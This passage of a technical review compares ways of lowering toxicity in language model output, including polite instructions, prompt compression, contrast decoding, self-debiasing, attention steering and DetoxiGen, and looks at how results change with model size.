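| Write like a wise and peaceful person, such as Gandhi | 0.261 |
| Be polite and pleasant, and avoid offending a socially aware audience | 0.280 |
| Continue in a friendlier, more socially acceptable way | 0.290 |
| Say nothing harmful | 0.293 |
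| Be harmless and ethical; avoid toxic, racist or sexist language | 0.306 |
| Write like a caring friend or therapist | 0.326 |
| Show no misogyny or gender bias | 0.354 |
| No instruction | 0.385 |
| Include nothing harmful, racist, sexist, toxic or illegal | 0.389 |
| Be harmless, polite and respectful; avoid toxicity, racism and sexism | 0.404 |

The best instruction lowered toxicity probability by 39%, while two others had no benefit. With 5,000 openings, differences of up to about 0.02 could be chance, so it is unclear whether the last instruction did harm. It didn't help, although a developer might well have picked it as the most thorough of the eleven.

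The four instructions that mention racism, sexism or misogyny average 0.363, and the other seven average 0.277. Perhaps naming a prejudice makes text about it more likely, even when the instruction forbids it. Eleven instructions are too few to establish this, and the ones that name prejudices also tend to be longer, which might explain the difference.

Suau and colleagues also tried twelve instructions designed to make the output more toxic. Asking for text as harmful and unethical as possible raised toxicity probability to 0.860. Telling the model that it was toxic and always mean left the probability at 0.387, even though the matching instruction to be positive and nice had been the most effective of the polite ones.

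In the same paper, Suau and colleagues propose a method that weakens the response of neurons active on toxic text, and it worked better than any of the polite instructions. It lowered toxicity probability to 0.175 on its own and to 0.131 when combined with the instruction to write like a wise and peaceful person, so a written prompt can still improve the results of a stronger method.

Cao, Fatemi and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Features for Efficient Multi-Subject Controlled Text Generation*, found a similar gap on GPT4All-J, a 6-billion-parameter model also trained to follow instructions. They told the model to continue a sentence without rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language, which is close to the Perspective API's definition of toxicity, and warned that violations would not be accepted. On toxic openings, expected maximum toxicity fell 19%, from 0.69 to 0.56. Similar instructions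 against insults, threats and sexual content lowered the corresponding scores by only 0.04 to 0.07.

Their own method reduced expected maximum toxicity to 0.34. It uses small additional networks to estimate how likely each candidate token is to lead to toxic text, and makes risky tokens less probable. As with Quark, the Perspective API both guided the training and scored the results, so the comparison somewhat favours their method. The gap of 0.22 is probably too large to be explained by this alone.

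### The ability to follow instructions

Size may matter because a prompt works only if the model can make use of it. Small base models often fail to pick up the behavior a prompt is meant to produce, and larger ones are better at it. Other results from Askell and colleagues fit this explanation. They also tested versions of their models with extra training on code. Putting their 14 conversations before programming problems made the smaller models solve fewer problems and the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models solve more. The conversations seem to have confused the small models, which might also explain why steering raised their expected maximum toxicity.

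The best evidence comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which compared two models of the same size (175 billion parameters). One was the base model GPT-3, and the other was InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI trained further on human demonstrations and on people's rankings of its outputs. With an instruction to be respectful, InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3, according to both the Perspective API and human raters. Without the instruction, the two were about equally toxic. When the instruction asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3.

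The extra training therefore made the toxicity of the model's output depend more on the instruction, but did not lower it by default. If larger base models are also more responsive to prompts, a polite prompt should reduce their toxicity more than it does for smaller models, and a hostile one should increase it more.

The LLaMA result does not fit this explanation well. Touvron and colleagues report that the 65-billion-parameter model could follow basic instructions without further training, yet this same model became more toxic when the instruction asked for politeness. The ability to follow instructions is evidently not enough for such prompts to reduce toxicity. Falcon-7B-instruct also suggests this, since it produced far more toxic text on request but did not respond to two reasonable requests for harmless text.

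One possible reason is that a base model treats an instruction as part of a document. On the web, a request to complete a sentence politely and without bias might well appear next to offensive material, for example in a discussion of prejudice or a test of content moderation. A larger model could be better at learning that association. This explanation is speculative, and none of the experiments tested it.

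A simpler possibility is that the sentence used with LLaMA happened to suit some models better than others. Changing only the wording on Falcon-7B-instruct moved the effect from a 39% reduction to a 5% increase, while changing the size of LLaMA with the wording fixed moved it from a 24% reduction to a 10% increase. The two experiments use different measures, but they suggest that wording can matter at least as much as size. Because each LLaMA model was tested with only one sentence, the effects of wording and size can't be separated.

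The experiments with conversations also used one prompt each, so they have the same weakness. But 14 conversations show much more clearly than a single sentence what kind of text should follow, and a base model may be less likely to continue them in the wrong way. The two sets of models are also less comparable than their overlapping parameter counts suggest. Anthropic's strong reductions appeared at 13 and 52 billion parameters, and most of the contrast was with models far smaller than any LLaMA model. Models could well become easier to steer between 100 million and 7 billion parameters without improving further between 7 and 65 billion.

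## Long prompts compressed into a few vectors and used as a contrast

A prompt can also show a model what to avoid. Wingate and colleagues ran GPT-2 with a long list of insults in front of its input and again with a list of kind sentences, then lowered the probability of words that were more likely after the insults than after the kind sentences. This reduced toxicity, but less in larger models, whereas Anthropic's example conversations had more effect in larger models. Wingate and colleagues also found that a single learned vector could replace the list of insults, which was about 900 tokens long, and often worked better.

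### Training a short prompt to imitate a long one

The list had to be long to cover the many ways text can be toxic, but it filled most of the 1,024 tokens that GPT-2 can process at once. Wingate and colleagues therefore trained soft prompts to have the same effect as written ones, a method they call *prompt compression*.

Write C for the written prompt, **P** for the soft prompt and X for a piece of ordinary text. Training looks for the **P** that minimises

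L(**P**) = E[ D_KL( p(X | C) ‖ p(X | **P**) ) ],

where E stands for the average over many texts X. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions p and q is

D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) ),

with the sum running over all possible outcomes x. Suppose the model gives two words a probability of 0.5 each after the written prompt, but 0.9 and 0.1 after the soft prompt. The divergence is then 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. Because p(x) weights each term, the loss is highest when the soft prompt makes something improbable that the written prompt makes likely.

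Each training step draws text from the Pile, a large and varied text collection, and compares the model's predictions for that text after C and after **P**. Wingate and colleagues trained each soft prompt for 75,000 steps, which took one to four hours on a single graphics processor.

Context distillation uses almost the same loss but trains the model's weights instead of a soft prompt. Prompt compression doesn't need a toxicity scorer or examples of good answers, because its target is the model's own response to the written prompt.

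Wingate and colleagues first compressed random passages from the Pile, using four GPT-2 models with 117 million (elsewhere counted as 124 million), 345 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters. At every size, soft prompts with more vectors matched the written prompts more closely. For a given number of vectors, the divergence between the two was similar in all four models, so poor compression is unlikely to explain why steering works less well in the larger ones.

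### What a compressed prompt keeps

Wingate and colleagues tested what information gets lost by compressing a short paragraph about two bakers from Paris who like to travel and asking GPT-2 XL, the largest model, questions about it. Accuracy fell as the soft prompt got shorter, but less for questions about general themes than for questions about details that the paragraph mentions once. They also asked the model to repeat the paragraph. With 64 vectors, it still gave a high probability to words that carry the main facts, such as the bakers' names and home city. With one vector, it raised the probability of little more than a few words, including "Frank" and "France".

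In another test, Wingate and colleagues compressed two written prompts into 32 vectors each. One prompt consisted of sentences about cats, and the other was meant to produce negative text. They used the compressed prompts to steer the model as it continued "I thought the movie was" 100 times per condition.

| Prompt | Continuations that mention cats | Negative continuations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20% |
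| Cats, written | 60% | 34% |
| Cats, compressed | 69% | 31% |
| Negative, written | 0% | 92% |
| Negative, compressed | 0% | 94% |
| Both, written | 50% | 65% |
| Both, compressed | 23% | 76% |

They suggest that compressed prompts may capture the essence of a text better than the text itself, and so steer better. But with 100 continuations per condition, the differences between 60% and 69% and between 92% and 94% could easily be due to chance. The test shows more clearly that two soft prompts can work together, though each has less effect than alone.

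### Weighing each word against two contexts

Wingate and colleagues assembled the toxic context by hand from racist, sexist and vulgar text. They varied the spelling and grammar to keep the model from picking up an accidental pattern, tried three versions, and kept the longest and most diverse. The polite context begins with an introduction that describes the lines to follow as kind and uplifting, then gives about thirty short lines, including "Everyone loves kittens" and the single word "grace".

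The model runs three times for every token it generates: once on the text so far, once with the polite context in front of that text, and once with the toxic context in front. Call the resulting probabilities of a token x p(x), p⁺(x) and p⁻(x). The program combines them into

p_new(x) ∝ p(x) × [ p⁺(x) / (p⁺(x) + p⁻(x)) ]^ω

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. By Bayes' rule, the fraction in brackets is the probability that the token came from the polite context, if both contexts were equally likely to begin with. The exponent ω (omega) sets the strength of the steering. GeDi uses a similar rule but needs a separately trained model to supply p⁺ and p⁻.

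As an illustration with invented numbers, take an insult and a neutral word that are equally likely without steering.

| | Insult | Neutral word |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with no context, p | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| After the polite context, p⁺ | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| After the toxic context, p⁻ | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| p⁺ / (p⁺ + p⁻) | 0.0625 | 0.60 |
| Weight at ω = 1 | 0.00625 | 0.060 |
| Weight at ω = 2 | 0.00039 | 0.036 |

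At ω = 1, the neutral word becomes 9.6 times as likely as the insult, and at ω = 2, about 92 times as likely. At ω = 10, which Wingate and colleagues used in one experiment, it becomes billions of times as likely.

The rule can lower a word's weight much more than it can raise it. A word that is equally likely after both contexts gets a fraction of 0.5, and no word can get more than 1. At ω = 1, the polite context can therefore at most double a word's weight relative to such a word, while the toxic context can push that weight close to zero. DExperts instead multiplies by the ratio p⁺/p⁻, which has no upper limit. With α = 1 and the same numbers, it would make the neutral word 22.5 times more likely than the insult.

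### Results on GPT-2

Wingate and colleagues tested the method on 2,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts, sampling the usual 25 continuations of each and scoring them with the Perspective API. They describe their random sample as balanced between toxic and non-toxic openings, although only about 22% of the whole benchmark is toxic. Their toxicity levels are therefore hard to compare with those in other papers, but the model sizes can be compared with each other because they all continued the same openings.

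With the written contexts, toxicity fell as ω rose, and the effect was weaker on larger models. The compressed contexts also had a weaker effect on larger models. Nearly all of them reduced toxicity at least as well as the written ones, and soft prompts of a single vector often did best.

Stronger steering also made the output less fluent. Wingate and colleagues measured perplexity with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, using 3,000 continuations for each setting. Perplexity generally rose as toxicity fell. At equal perplexity, the compressed contexts usually gave lower toxicity than the written ones. Soft prompts of one, two or four vectors often reached the lowest toxicity without further loss of fluency.

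Wingate and colleagues write that the success of very short prompts "is not well understood". They guess that the shortest ones capture only the essential attribute, in this case toxicity. This fits the test with the bakers, where general themes survived compression better than details. Details in a steering context may even do harm. A list of insults also contains ordinary words, and if the written list makes those words more probable, the rule will penalise them too. A single vector has less room for such details, but nobody has checked whether this explains why very short prompts work.

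The evidence is cleaner than Quark's in one respect, because Wingate and colleagues didn't use the Perspective API to write or compress the contexts. It is less clear how the method ranks against others. Wingate and colleagues consider it, at its highest strength, competitive with PPLM, which they call the best decoding method of the time. But PPLM hardly reduced toxicity in the tests by Liu and colleagues, so matching it may not mean much. Wingate and colleagues acknowledge that Quark reduces toxicity more, and they expect their method to be less effective against subtle sexism and other bias that doesn't use offensive words.

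### Small models as the source of the contrast

The model that supplies p⁺ and p⁻ can differ from the one that writes the text, as long as both use the same vocabulary. Wingate and colleagues tried every pairing of the four GPT-2 models at ω = 10, with both the written contexts and soft prompts of 64 vectors. Toxicity fell most when the smallest model supplied the contrast, whatever the size of the model that wrote the text. Other settings gave similar results. A later experiment with a soft prompt trained on toxic text gave the opposite result.

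Using the smallest model also takes less compute. If the compute for a run is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, two extra runs of the smallest GPT-2 add about 16% to the compute needed to run GPT-2 XL, while two extra runs of GPT-2 XL add 200%.

The pairings help explain why the method works less well on larger models. When each model steers itself, a weak effect could mean either that the large model's output is hard to shift or that its two contexts produce too little contrast. In the pairings, the model that writes the text stays the same while the source of the contrast changes. Since larger sources did worse, weak contrast must be at least part of the reason.

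Larger models may produce less contrast because they follow the opening more closely, though this is a guess, and Wingate and colleagues do not offer an explanation. Rae and colleagues found that larger Gopher models matched the tone of an opening more closely. If the opening is a sentence from a news report, a large model may return to news even after 900 tokens of insults, while a small model keeps producing insults. The large model's p⁺ and p⁻ would then be closer together. If it gave the insult probabilities of 0.05 and 0.15 and the neutral word 0.11 and 0.09, the neutral word would become only 2.2 times likelier at ω = 1, compared with 9.6 times in the earlier example.

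In that example, raising ω to 3 would restore the lost strength, since 2.2³ is about 10.6. A larger model that shows a weaker effect at the same ω may therefore just need a higher ω to be steered as far. A fairer test would compare how much toxicity falls at each model size for the same relative increase in perplexity.

The conflict with Anthropic's result is also smaller than it looks. The larger reductions in that experiment appeared only in models with at least 13 billion parameters, far more than the largest GPT-2 has. The two methods also require different abilities. Example conversations work only if the model imitates their politeness. The contrast method works as long as insults in the prompt make the model more likely to produce insults, and ω can amplify even a slight difference.

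### Self-debiasing

The idea of using a toxic prompt as a contrast is older. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, compared a toxic prompt with no prompt at all. Their prompt announces that the following text contains, for example, rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language. For each candidate word w after the text x, they compute

Δ(w) = p(w | x) − p(w | toxic prompt, x).

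If Δ(w) is zero or positive, the word keeps its weight. If it is negative, the program multiplies the word's probability by e^(λΔ(w)), where λ (lambda) sets the strength, but never by less than 0.01. In the earlier example, the insult's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.30 after the toxic prompt, so Δ is −0.20. At λ = 10 its weight falls to 13.5% of the original, and at λ = 50 it reaches the minimum of 1%. The neutral word's probability falls from 0.10 to 0.08, so its Δ is positive and it keeps its full weight.

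This rule depends on the difference between two probabilities, while the rule of Wingate and colleagues depends on their ratio, and the distinction matters for rare words. If the toxic prompt raises a slur's probability from 0.001 to 0.010, Δ is only −0.009, and λ = 10 lowers the slur's weight by just 9%. The ratio rule would change the weight much more, because the probability has risen tenfold.

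Schick and colleagues give two reasons for not simply asking for harmless text. Language models of the time often handled negation badly, and a text introduced as "not racist" probably has something to do with racism, or nobody would say so. The request would therefore steer the model towards the subject it was meant to avoid. This may also be why instructions that named racism or sexism did worse with Falcon-7B-instruct.

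They tested the method on GPT-2 XL with 1,225 openings that tend to make many models produce highly toxic text, and generated one continuation per opening. The table shows the share of continuations that the Perspective API scored at 0.5 or more and the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Method | Toxic continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | 17.5 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 45.7% | 17.6 |
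| Self-debiasing, λ = 50 | 34.7% | 19.2 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 100 | 29.5% | 21.4 |
| List of 403 banned words | 44.5% | not reported |
| DAPT | 51.5% | 18.8 |
| DAPT and self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 40.8% | 18.9 |

These results may understate how well DAPT works, because Schick and colleagues trained it on only 10,000 documents, while Gehman and colleagues used roughly 150,000. Human raters confirmed the effect of self-debiasing on 100 of the openings, where the share of continuations they judged toxic fell from 39% to 20% at λ = 100. They also rated the steered text slightly more fluent and coherent, despite its higher perplexity.

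Schick and colleagues compared model sizes only on *self-diagnosis*, not on toxic output. In self-diagnosis, a model answers yes or no when asked whether a text has some undesirable attribute. Averaged over six attributes, including toxicity and threats, GPT-2 XL was right 72.7% of the time and the 11-billion-parameter T5 87.3%. The smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance on any of the six.

Although the small GPT-2 failed to recognise toxic text, it supplied the most effective contrast in the experiments of Wingate and colleagues, so larger models are not necessarily better at steering. Apparently a model can respond usefully to a toxic context without being able to answer questions about toxicity. The type of prompt may matter, since Wingate and colleagues used a long list of examples, while Schick and colleagues used a description, which a small model may not understand.

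Self-debiasing itself has been compared across model sizes only for stereotypes. Schick and colleagues applied it to two versions of BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words, and counted how often each gave the more stereotypical of two sentences a higher probability. This share, ideally 50%, fell from 60.5% to 56.8% in the 110-million-parameter version and from 59.7% to 56.4% in the 336-million-parameter version. The effect was about the same in both, but the sizes are too close to reveal much of a trend.

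### Steering inside the attention layers

Other researchers apply the contrast inside the network, before it computes word probabilities. *Self-Detoxifying Language Models via Toxification Reversal* (Leong, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) puts two short prefixes in front of the same text, one describing it as abusive, obscene, racist and so on, and the other as kind, polite and supportive.

Each attention layer contains several *heads*, which collect information from earlier positions and output a vector. Write v⁻ and v⁺ for a head's output at the last token after the toxic and the polite prefix. The difference v⁻ − v⁺ points in the direction in which the toxic prefix pushes the model. The program then runs the model on the text without a prefix and changes the head's normal output v to

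v_new = v − s × (v⁻ − v⁺).

The factor s is at least 1 and grows with the length of the difference vector and with the similarity between v and the head's output for the toxic prefix, so heads that seem to carry more toxicity get a larger correction. Finally, the program rescales each layer's outputs to their original overall length, which limits the damage to fluency.

The polite prefix mainly helps fluency. When Leong and colleagues left it out and compared the toxic prefix with no prefix, toxicity probability on non-toxic openings fell slightly, from 17.5% to 15.2%, but perplexity rose from 13.1 to 15.8. They also found that corrections in the lower half of the network contributed little.

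*Fine-Grained Detoxification via Instance-Level Prefixes for Large Language Models* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the fixed prefixes with ones adapted to each opening. The model writes several continuations of the opening and rates their toxicity by self-diagnosis. The worst example of each of six kinds of toxicity, such as threats and profanity, becomes a toxic prefix, and the least toxic continuation becomes the polite one. This gives six difference vectors. To combine them, the program discards the smaller values in each vector, determines whether positive or negative values dominate at each position, and keeps the largest value with that sign.

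Both groups tested GPT-2 Large and scored the output with the same classifier, which Leong and colleagues had trained to imitate the Perspective API. The table shows toxicity probability, and perplexity on toxic openings. The last row comes from Yi and colleagues, and the rest from Leong and colleagues.

| Method | Non-toxic openings | Toxic openings | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2% | 84.2% | 11.9 |
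| Self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 32.3% | 80.6% | 14.2 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 100 | 20.3% | 65.5% | 23.3 |
| Toxification reversal | 17.5% | 62.5% | 13.8 |
| Instance-level prefixes | 15.4% | 51.9% | 22.9 |

Toxification reversal reduced toxicity slightly more than the strongest self-debiasing and harmed fluency much less. Instance-level prefixes reduced toxicity further but raised perplexity by 76% over the unsteered model in the same paper, compared with 17% for toxification reversal. They also require the model to generate and evaluate several texts before it starts the continuation.

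In tests by Leong and colleagues, DExperts scored better than toxification reversal, with a toxicity probability of 42.2% on toxic openings. But three human evaluators found toxification reversal less toxic in 19% of comparisons and DExperts less toxic in 9%, with ties in the rest. The sample had only 50 openings and the evaluators agreed only modestly with each other, so the two methods may be about equally good.

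Leong and colleagues tested only one model size. They warn that the method may not suit smaller models, because it can suppress only the kinds of toxicity the model has learned to associate with the words in the prefix. They also cite Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic as showing that a polite prefix alone prevents harmful output only in models with more than 22 billion parameters. The effect of a polite request on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA suggests that toxicity scores have no such sharp threshold.

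Yi and colleagues report that instance-level prefixes consistently reduced toxicity in four models with 460 million to 7 billion parameters. In the smallest, expected maximum toxicity fell by 23%, from 0.650 to 0.498, and toxicity probability fell by 40%, from 0.74 to 0.44. They describe the results for the largest, Llama-2-7B, as similar. In a separate test with questions meant to provoke offensive answers, their method lowered Llama-2-7B's expected maximum toxicity from 0.62 to 0.44. Toxification reversal lowered it to 0.48 and self-debiasing to 0.53.

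Contrast can therefore still work at 7 billion parameters, well above the size of the largest GPT-2. But the four models also come from different developers and were trained on very different amounts of data. The 1.1-billion-parameter model, an early version of TinyLlama, was trained on only about 105 billion tokens, while the 460-million-parameter model was trained on about a trillion. So we can't tell from their similar reductions whether size by itself makes the method stronger or weaker.

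## A soft prompt trained on toxic text and then subtracted

The toxic prompts in the contrast experiments so far were written text or vectors that imitated it. A soft prompt can also be trained directly on a large collection of toxic writing. Niu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) used such a prompt in DetoxiGen, a method described in *Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding*. DetoxiGen runs the model once with the toxic prompt and once without it, then lowers the probability of words that the prompt makes more likely.

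DetoxiGen worked about equally well on all four sizes of GPT-2, but less well on the largest Llama-2 model than on the two smaller ones. A toxic prompt also worked best on the same model that wrote the text. That result seems to conflict with Wingate and colleagues' experiments, in which the smallest GPT-2 was the best source of contrast for every size.

### Training a model to write toxic text

Niu and colleagues trained the soft prompt only on toxic online comments from a public Jigsaw dataset. They counted a comment as toxic if more than half of its human annotators did. This gave them about 160,000 comments and left out about 1.4 million non-toxic ones.

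The soft prompt has 100 vectors. Training adjusts them by next-token prediction on the toxic comments and leaves the model's weights frozen. The model imitates toxic comments when the trained prompt precedes its input, but is otherwise still the original base model.

One copy of the weights can therefore serve both purposes. For GPT-2 Large, which has a width of 1,280, the soft prompt adds 128,000 numbers, while DExperts needs two extra fine-tuned models. DetoxiGen saves memory but not much time, because the model still has to run twice for every token.

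Developers also don't need to collect harmless examples to match the toxic ones. Niu and colleagues expect a soft prompt to need less training data than full fine-tuning, but they report no test with fewer comments. Liu and colleagues tested DExperts with training sets of only about 650 comments and found that it reduced toxicity about as much as GeDi.

### Subtracting the toxic predictions

Write P_GEN(x) for the probability of a token x without the toxic prompt and P_DE(x) for its probability with the prompt. (DE stands for "detoxifier", a confusing name for the model that writes toxic text.) The new value is

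P_new(x) = P_GEN(x) + α [P_GEN(x) − P_DE(x)],

where α sets the strength of the steering. The program applies this rule only to the tokens that nucleus sampling would allow without steering, so it can't introduce a word that the unsteered model finds implausible. The program then replaces negative values with 0 and values above 1 with 1, and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1.

Here is one step with invented numbers and α = 5, the value that Niu and colleagues chose.

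| | Insult | Neutral word |
|---|---|---|
| Without the toxic prompt, P_GEN | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| With the toxic prompt, P_DE | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Difference, P_GEN − P_DE | −0.20 | 0.02 |
| Result of the formula | −0.90 | 0.20 |
| Value before rescaling | 0 | 0.20 |

The insult disappears from the list of candidates, and the neutral word doubles its weight.

The rule subtracts probabilities, but its effect on a word depends on their ratio, r = P_DE/P_GEN. The formula can be written as P_GEN × (1 + α − αr), which reaches zero when r = 1 + 1/α. At α = 5, any word that the toxic prompt makes at least 1.2 times as likely ends up with zero probability. This holds even for rare words, which self-debiasing hardly affects. Before rescaling, no word's probability can increase by more than a factor of 1 + α, or 6.

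Raising α soon stops helping because the cut-off for the ratio falls more and more slowly. It is 2 at α = 1, 1.2 at α = 5 and about 1.11 at α = 9, and it can never fall below 1. Niu and colleagues tried nine values of α on 1,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts. The table shows expected maximum toxicity and perplexity for some of those values.

| α | GPT-2 Large, toxicity | GPT-2 Large, perplexity | Llama-2-7B, toxicity | Llama-2-7B, perplexity |
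|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.499 | 25.05 | 0.370 | 19.65 |
| 1 | 0.311 | 22.47 | 0.290 | 19.88 |
| 3 | 0.276 | 24.66 | 0.252 | 21.20 |
| 5 | 0.258 | 26.65 | 0.241 | 22.31 |
| 7 | 0.256 | 28.19 | 0.241 | 23.13 |
| 9 | 0.258 | 29.59 | 0.233 | 23.88 |

In GPT-2 Large, α = 1 achieves 78% of the toxicity reduction seen at α = 5, and perplexity is lower than without steering. Raising α above 5 hardly changes toxicity but keeps increasing perplexity. A developer who cares about fluency might choose a value well below 5.

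### Comparison with DExperts

The method most similar to DetoxiGen is a version of DExperts that Liu and colleagues call "anti-only". It contrasts the base model with a model fine-tuned on toxic comments and leaves out the expert trained on non-toxic ones. *UniDetox* (2025), which uses anti-only as a baseline, gives its rule as (1 + β) log p_base − β log p_toxic. DetoxiGen's rule, (1 + α) P_GEN − α P_DE, has the same form but uses probabilities instead of their logarithms. Niu and colleagues chose probabilities because these worked better in early experiments, but they give no figures.

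The table compares the methods on GPT-2 Large with non-toxic openings. Niu and colleagues left out the anti-only version, so its figures come from Liu and colleagues.

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.45 |
| DExperts, anti-only | 0.352 | 0.191 | 52.02 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.41 |
| DetoxiGen | 0.254 | 0.115 | 27.54 |

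The anti-only version doubles perplexity, while DetoxiGen barely raises it. Liu and colleagues attribute the loss of fluency to a less effective contrast between the base model and the anti-expert. A model fine-tuned on online comments differs from the base model in style and subject as well as toxicity, so subtracting it also penalises harmless words that are common in comments. The non-toxic expert, also trained on comments from that source, cancels much of this difference.

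DetoxiGen has no such expert either, so something else must keep its output fluent. The cap on how much a word can gain may help. Under the anti-only rule with α = 2, a word that is ten times less likely in the toxic model becomes 100 times more likely relative to a word on which the two models agree. DetoxiGen limits the same gain to a factor of 6. A soft prompt may also change the model's general style less than full fine-tuning does. Niu and colleagues did not test these explanations separately.

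DetoxiGen's advantage over DExperts in reducing toxicity is less certain than the table suggests. Niu and colleagues' figures for the earlier methods are identical to those Liu and colleagues published in 2021. But in Niu and colleagues' own tests on 1,000 openings, unsteered GPT-2 Large had a toxicity probability of 0.400 instead of the earlier 0.520. That gap is far too large to be chance, so the openings, the scorer or some other part of the test must have differed.

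Niu and colleagues report the same three figures for DetoxiGen on 10,000 new openings as on the 1,000 openings, so one set may be a copy of the other. If the figures come from the smaller set, the fair baseline is the one measured there, and DetoxiGen lowers expected maximum toxicity by 49% and toxicity probability by 71%. DExperts lowers them by 40% and 75% against its own baseline, so it is unclear which method reduces toxicity more. DetoxiGen's advantage in fluency is more certain, since it raises perplexity by about 10%, compared with 27% for DExperts.

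### Results by model size

Niu and colleagues trained a toxic prompt for each of seven models and used it to steer that model, with the 1,000 openings and α = 5 in every case. The first two columns of figures show expected maximum toxicity, and the last three show relative changes calculated from their results.

| Model | No steering | DetoxiGen | Fall in expected maximum toxicity | Fall in toxicity probability | Rise in perplexity |
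|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.511 | 0.264 | 48% | 71% | 21% |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.514 | 0.280 | 46% | 64% | 8% |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.499 | 0.254 | 49% | 71% | 10% |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.508 | 0.278 | 45% | 71% | 9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.370 | 0.241 | 35% | 64% | 17% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.371 | 0.248 | 33% | 59% | 17% |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.371 | 0.277 | 25% | 43% | 19% |

In GPT-2, the reduction stays nearly constant across the four model sizes. Wingate and colleagues found a weaker effect in the larger of these models, so that trend does not apply to every way of using a toxic prompt. Training may explain the difference. The influence of a written list of insults, or a compressed copy of it, depends on how strongly the model responds to it. Training on toxic comments keeps adjusting the soft prompt's vectors to make the model's predictions more like those comments, so it can partly make up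 for a weak response to written insults.

In Llama-2, the reduction in toxicity shrinks from 35% at 7 billion parameters to 25% at 70 billion. All three models start at the same level of toxicity, so absolute and relative reductions rank them the same way. The difference between 35% and 25% is too large to be explained by the choice of 1,000 openings.

The largest model's toxicity fell less than that of the smaller two, even though its perplexity rose by about as much, so the difference wasn't simply due to gentler steering. This is better evidence than the results of Wingate and colleagues that a larger model is harder to steer, because they compared sizes at equal settings of ω without matching the loss of fluency.

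Even so, the evidence for the trend comes mostly from one model. Niu and colleagues chose α using GPT-2 Large and Llama-2-7B and kept it for all the others, and those two models show the largest reductions in their families. A better α for Llama-2-70B would probably not close the gap of 0.036, since raising α from 5 to 9 lowered toxicity in the 7-billion-parameter model by only 0.008. The prompt's training is more likely to be the problem. Every prompt had 100 vectors and was trained with the same learning rate, and a rate that suits a 7-billion-parameter model may produce a poor prompt for one ten times larger. Niu and colleagues also report only one result per model.

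The smaller reductions across the Llama-2 models are also hard to interpret. Llama-2 was less toxic before steering, and all seven steered models ended up between 0.24 and 0.28. Even harmless text scores above zero, and taking the highest of 25 scores raises the result further, so the measure has a floor well above zero. A model that starts at 0.37 has less room to fall than one that starts at 0.51. This could explain why Llama-2-7B improved less than GPT-2, but not why Llama-2-70B improved less than Llama-2-7B.

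### Using one model's toxic prompt to steer another

A developer might want to save compute by training a toxic prompt once, on a small model, and using it to steer larger ones. Niu and colleagues tested every pairing of training model and steered model within each family. Each cell in the GPT-2 table gives expected maximum toxicity, with perplexity in brackets.

| Model that writes the text | No steering | Toxic prompt on small | On medium | On Large | On XL |
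|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.511 (49.9) | 0.264 (60.5) | 0.306 (76.8) | 0.318 (82.9) | 0.330 (91.0) |
| Medium | 0.514 (36.9) | 0.338 (38.4) | 0.280 (39.7) | 0.313 (51.0) | 0.331 (58.6) |
| Large | 0.499 (25.1) | 0.340 (25.8) | 0.322 (27.6) | 0.254 (27.5) | 0.314 (37.1) |
| XL | 0.508 (18.2) | 0.352 (18.5) | 0.339 (18.8) | 0.313 (19.8) | 0.278 (19.8) |

Every model was least toxic when the subtracted prompt had been trained on that same model. The same was true of Llama-2, although the margin was small for the 70-billion-parameter model, which scored 0.277 with its own prompt and 0.293 and 0.295 with the prompts from the two smaller models.

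Niu and colleagues write that each model also had its lowest perplexity in these same-size pairs, but their figures don't support this. Among the GPT-2 models, it is true only of the smallest, and GPT-2 XL had its highest perplexity with its own prompt, though by a very small margin.

They also compare pairs in which the two models swap roles, such as XL steering small and small steering XL. Toxicity is usually lower when the larger model supplies the toxic predictions, and they infer that larger models learn the toxic comments better. This is doubtful because perplexity rises by 82% when XL steers small but by only 2% when small steers XL. The lower toxicity in the first case may simply result from the text being much more disrupted.

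In the table, toxicity depends more on how close the two models are in size. As the model with the toxic prompt gets larger, toxicity rises when GPT-2 small generates the text but falls when GPT-2 XL does.

This is probably because models of different sizes assign different probabilities to ordinary words as well as toxic ones. For example, GPT-2 XL might give the right surname in a news story a probability of 0.40 and a harmless but wrong one 0.05, while the small model with the toxic prompt gives them 0.10 and 0.08. At α = 5, the formula would raise the right name to 1.90, which the program cuts to 1, and remove the wrong one. These changes are unrelated to toxicity, so they reduce the share of the steering that acts on it.

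In this example, the change happens to improve the text because the larger model makes better predictions. DetoxiGen builds on contrastive decoding, in which Xiang Lisa Li and colleagues used the difference between the predictions of a large and a small model to choose better words. This would explain why perplexity hardly rises when a small model steers a large one. When a large model steers a small one, the subtraction penalises words to which the large model rightly gives high probability, and the text gets much worse.

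*Detoxification for LLM* (2026) uses a small toxic model in a similar way, to help a larger model rewrite toxic text. It subtracts only at the tokens where the two models differ most, which leaves most of the vocabulary unchanged. However, the largest differences can still reflect a gap in ability between the models rather than toxicity.

### Which size of model steers best

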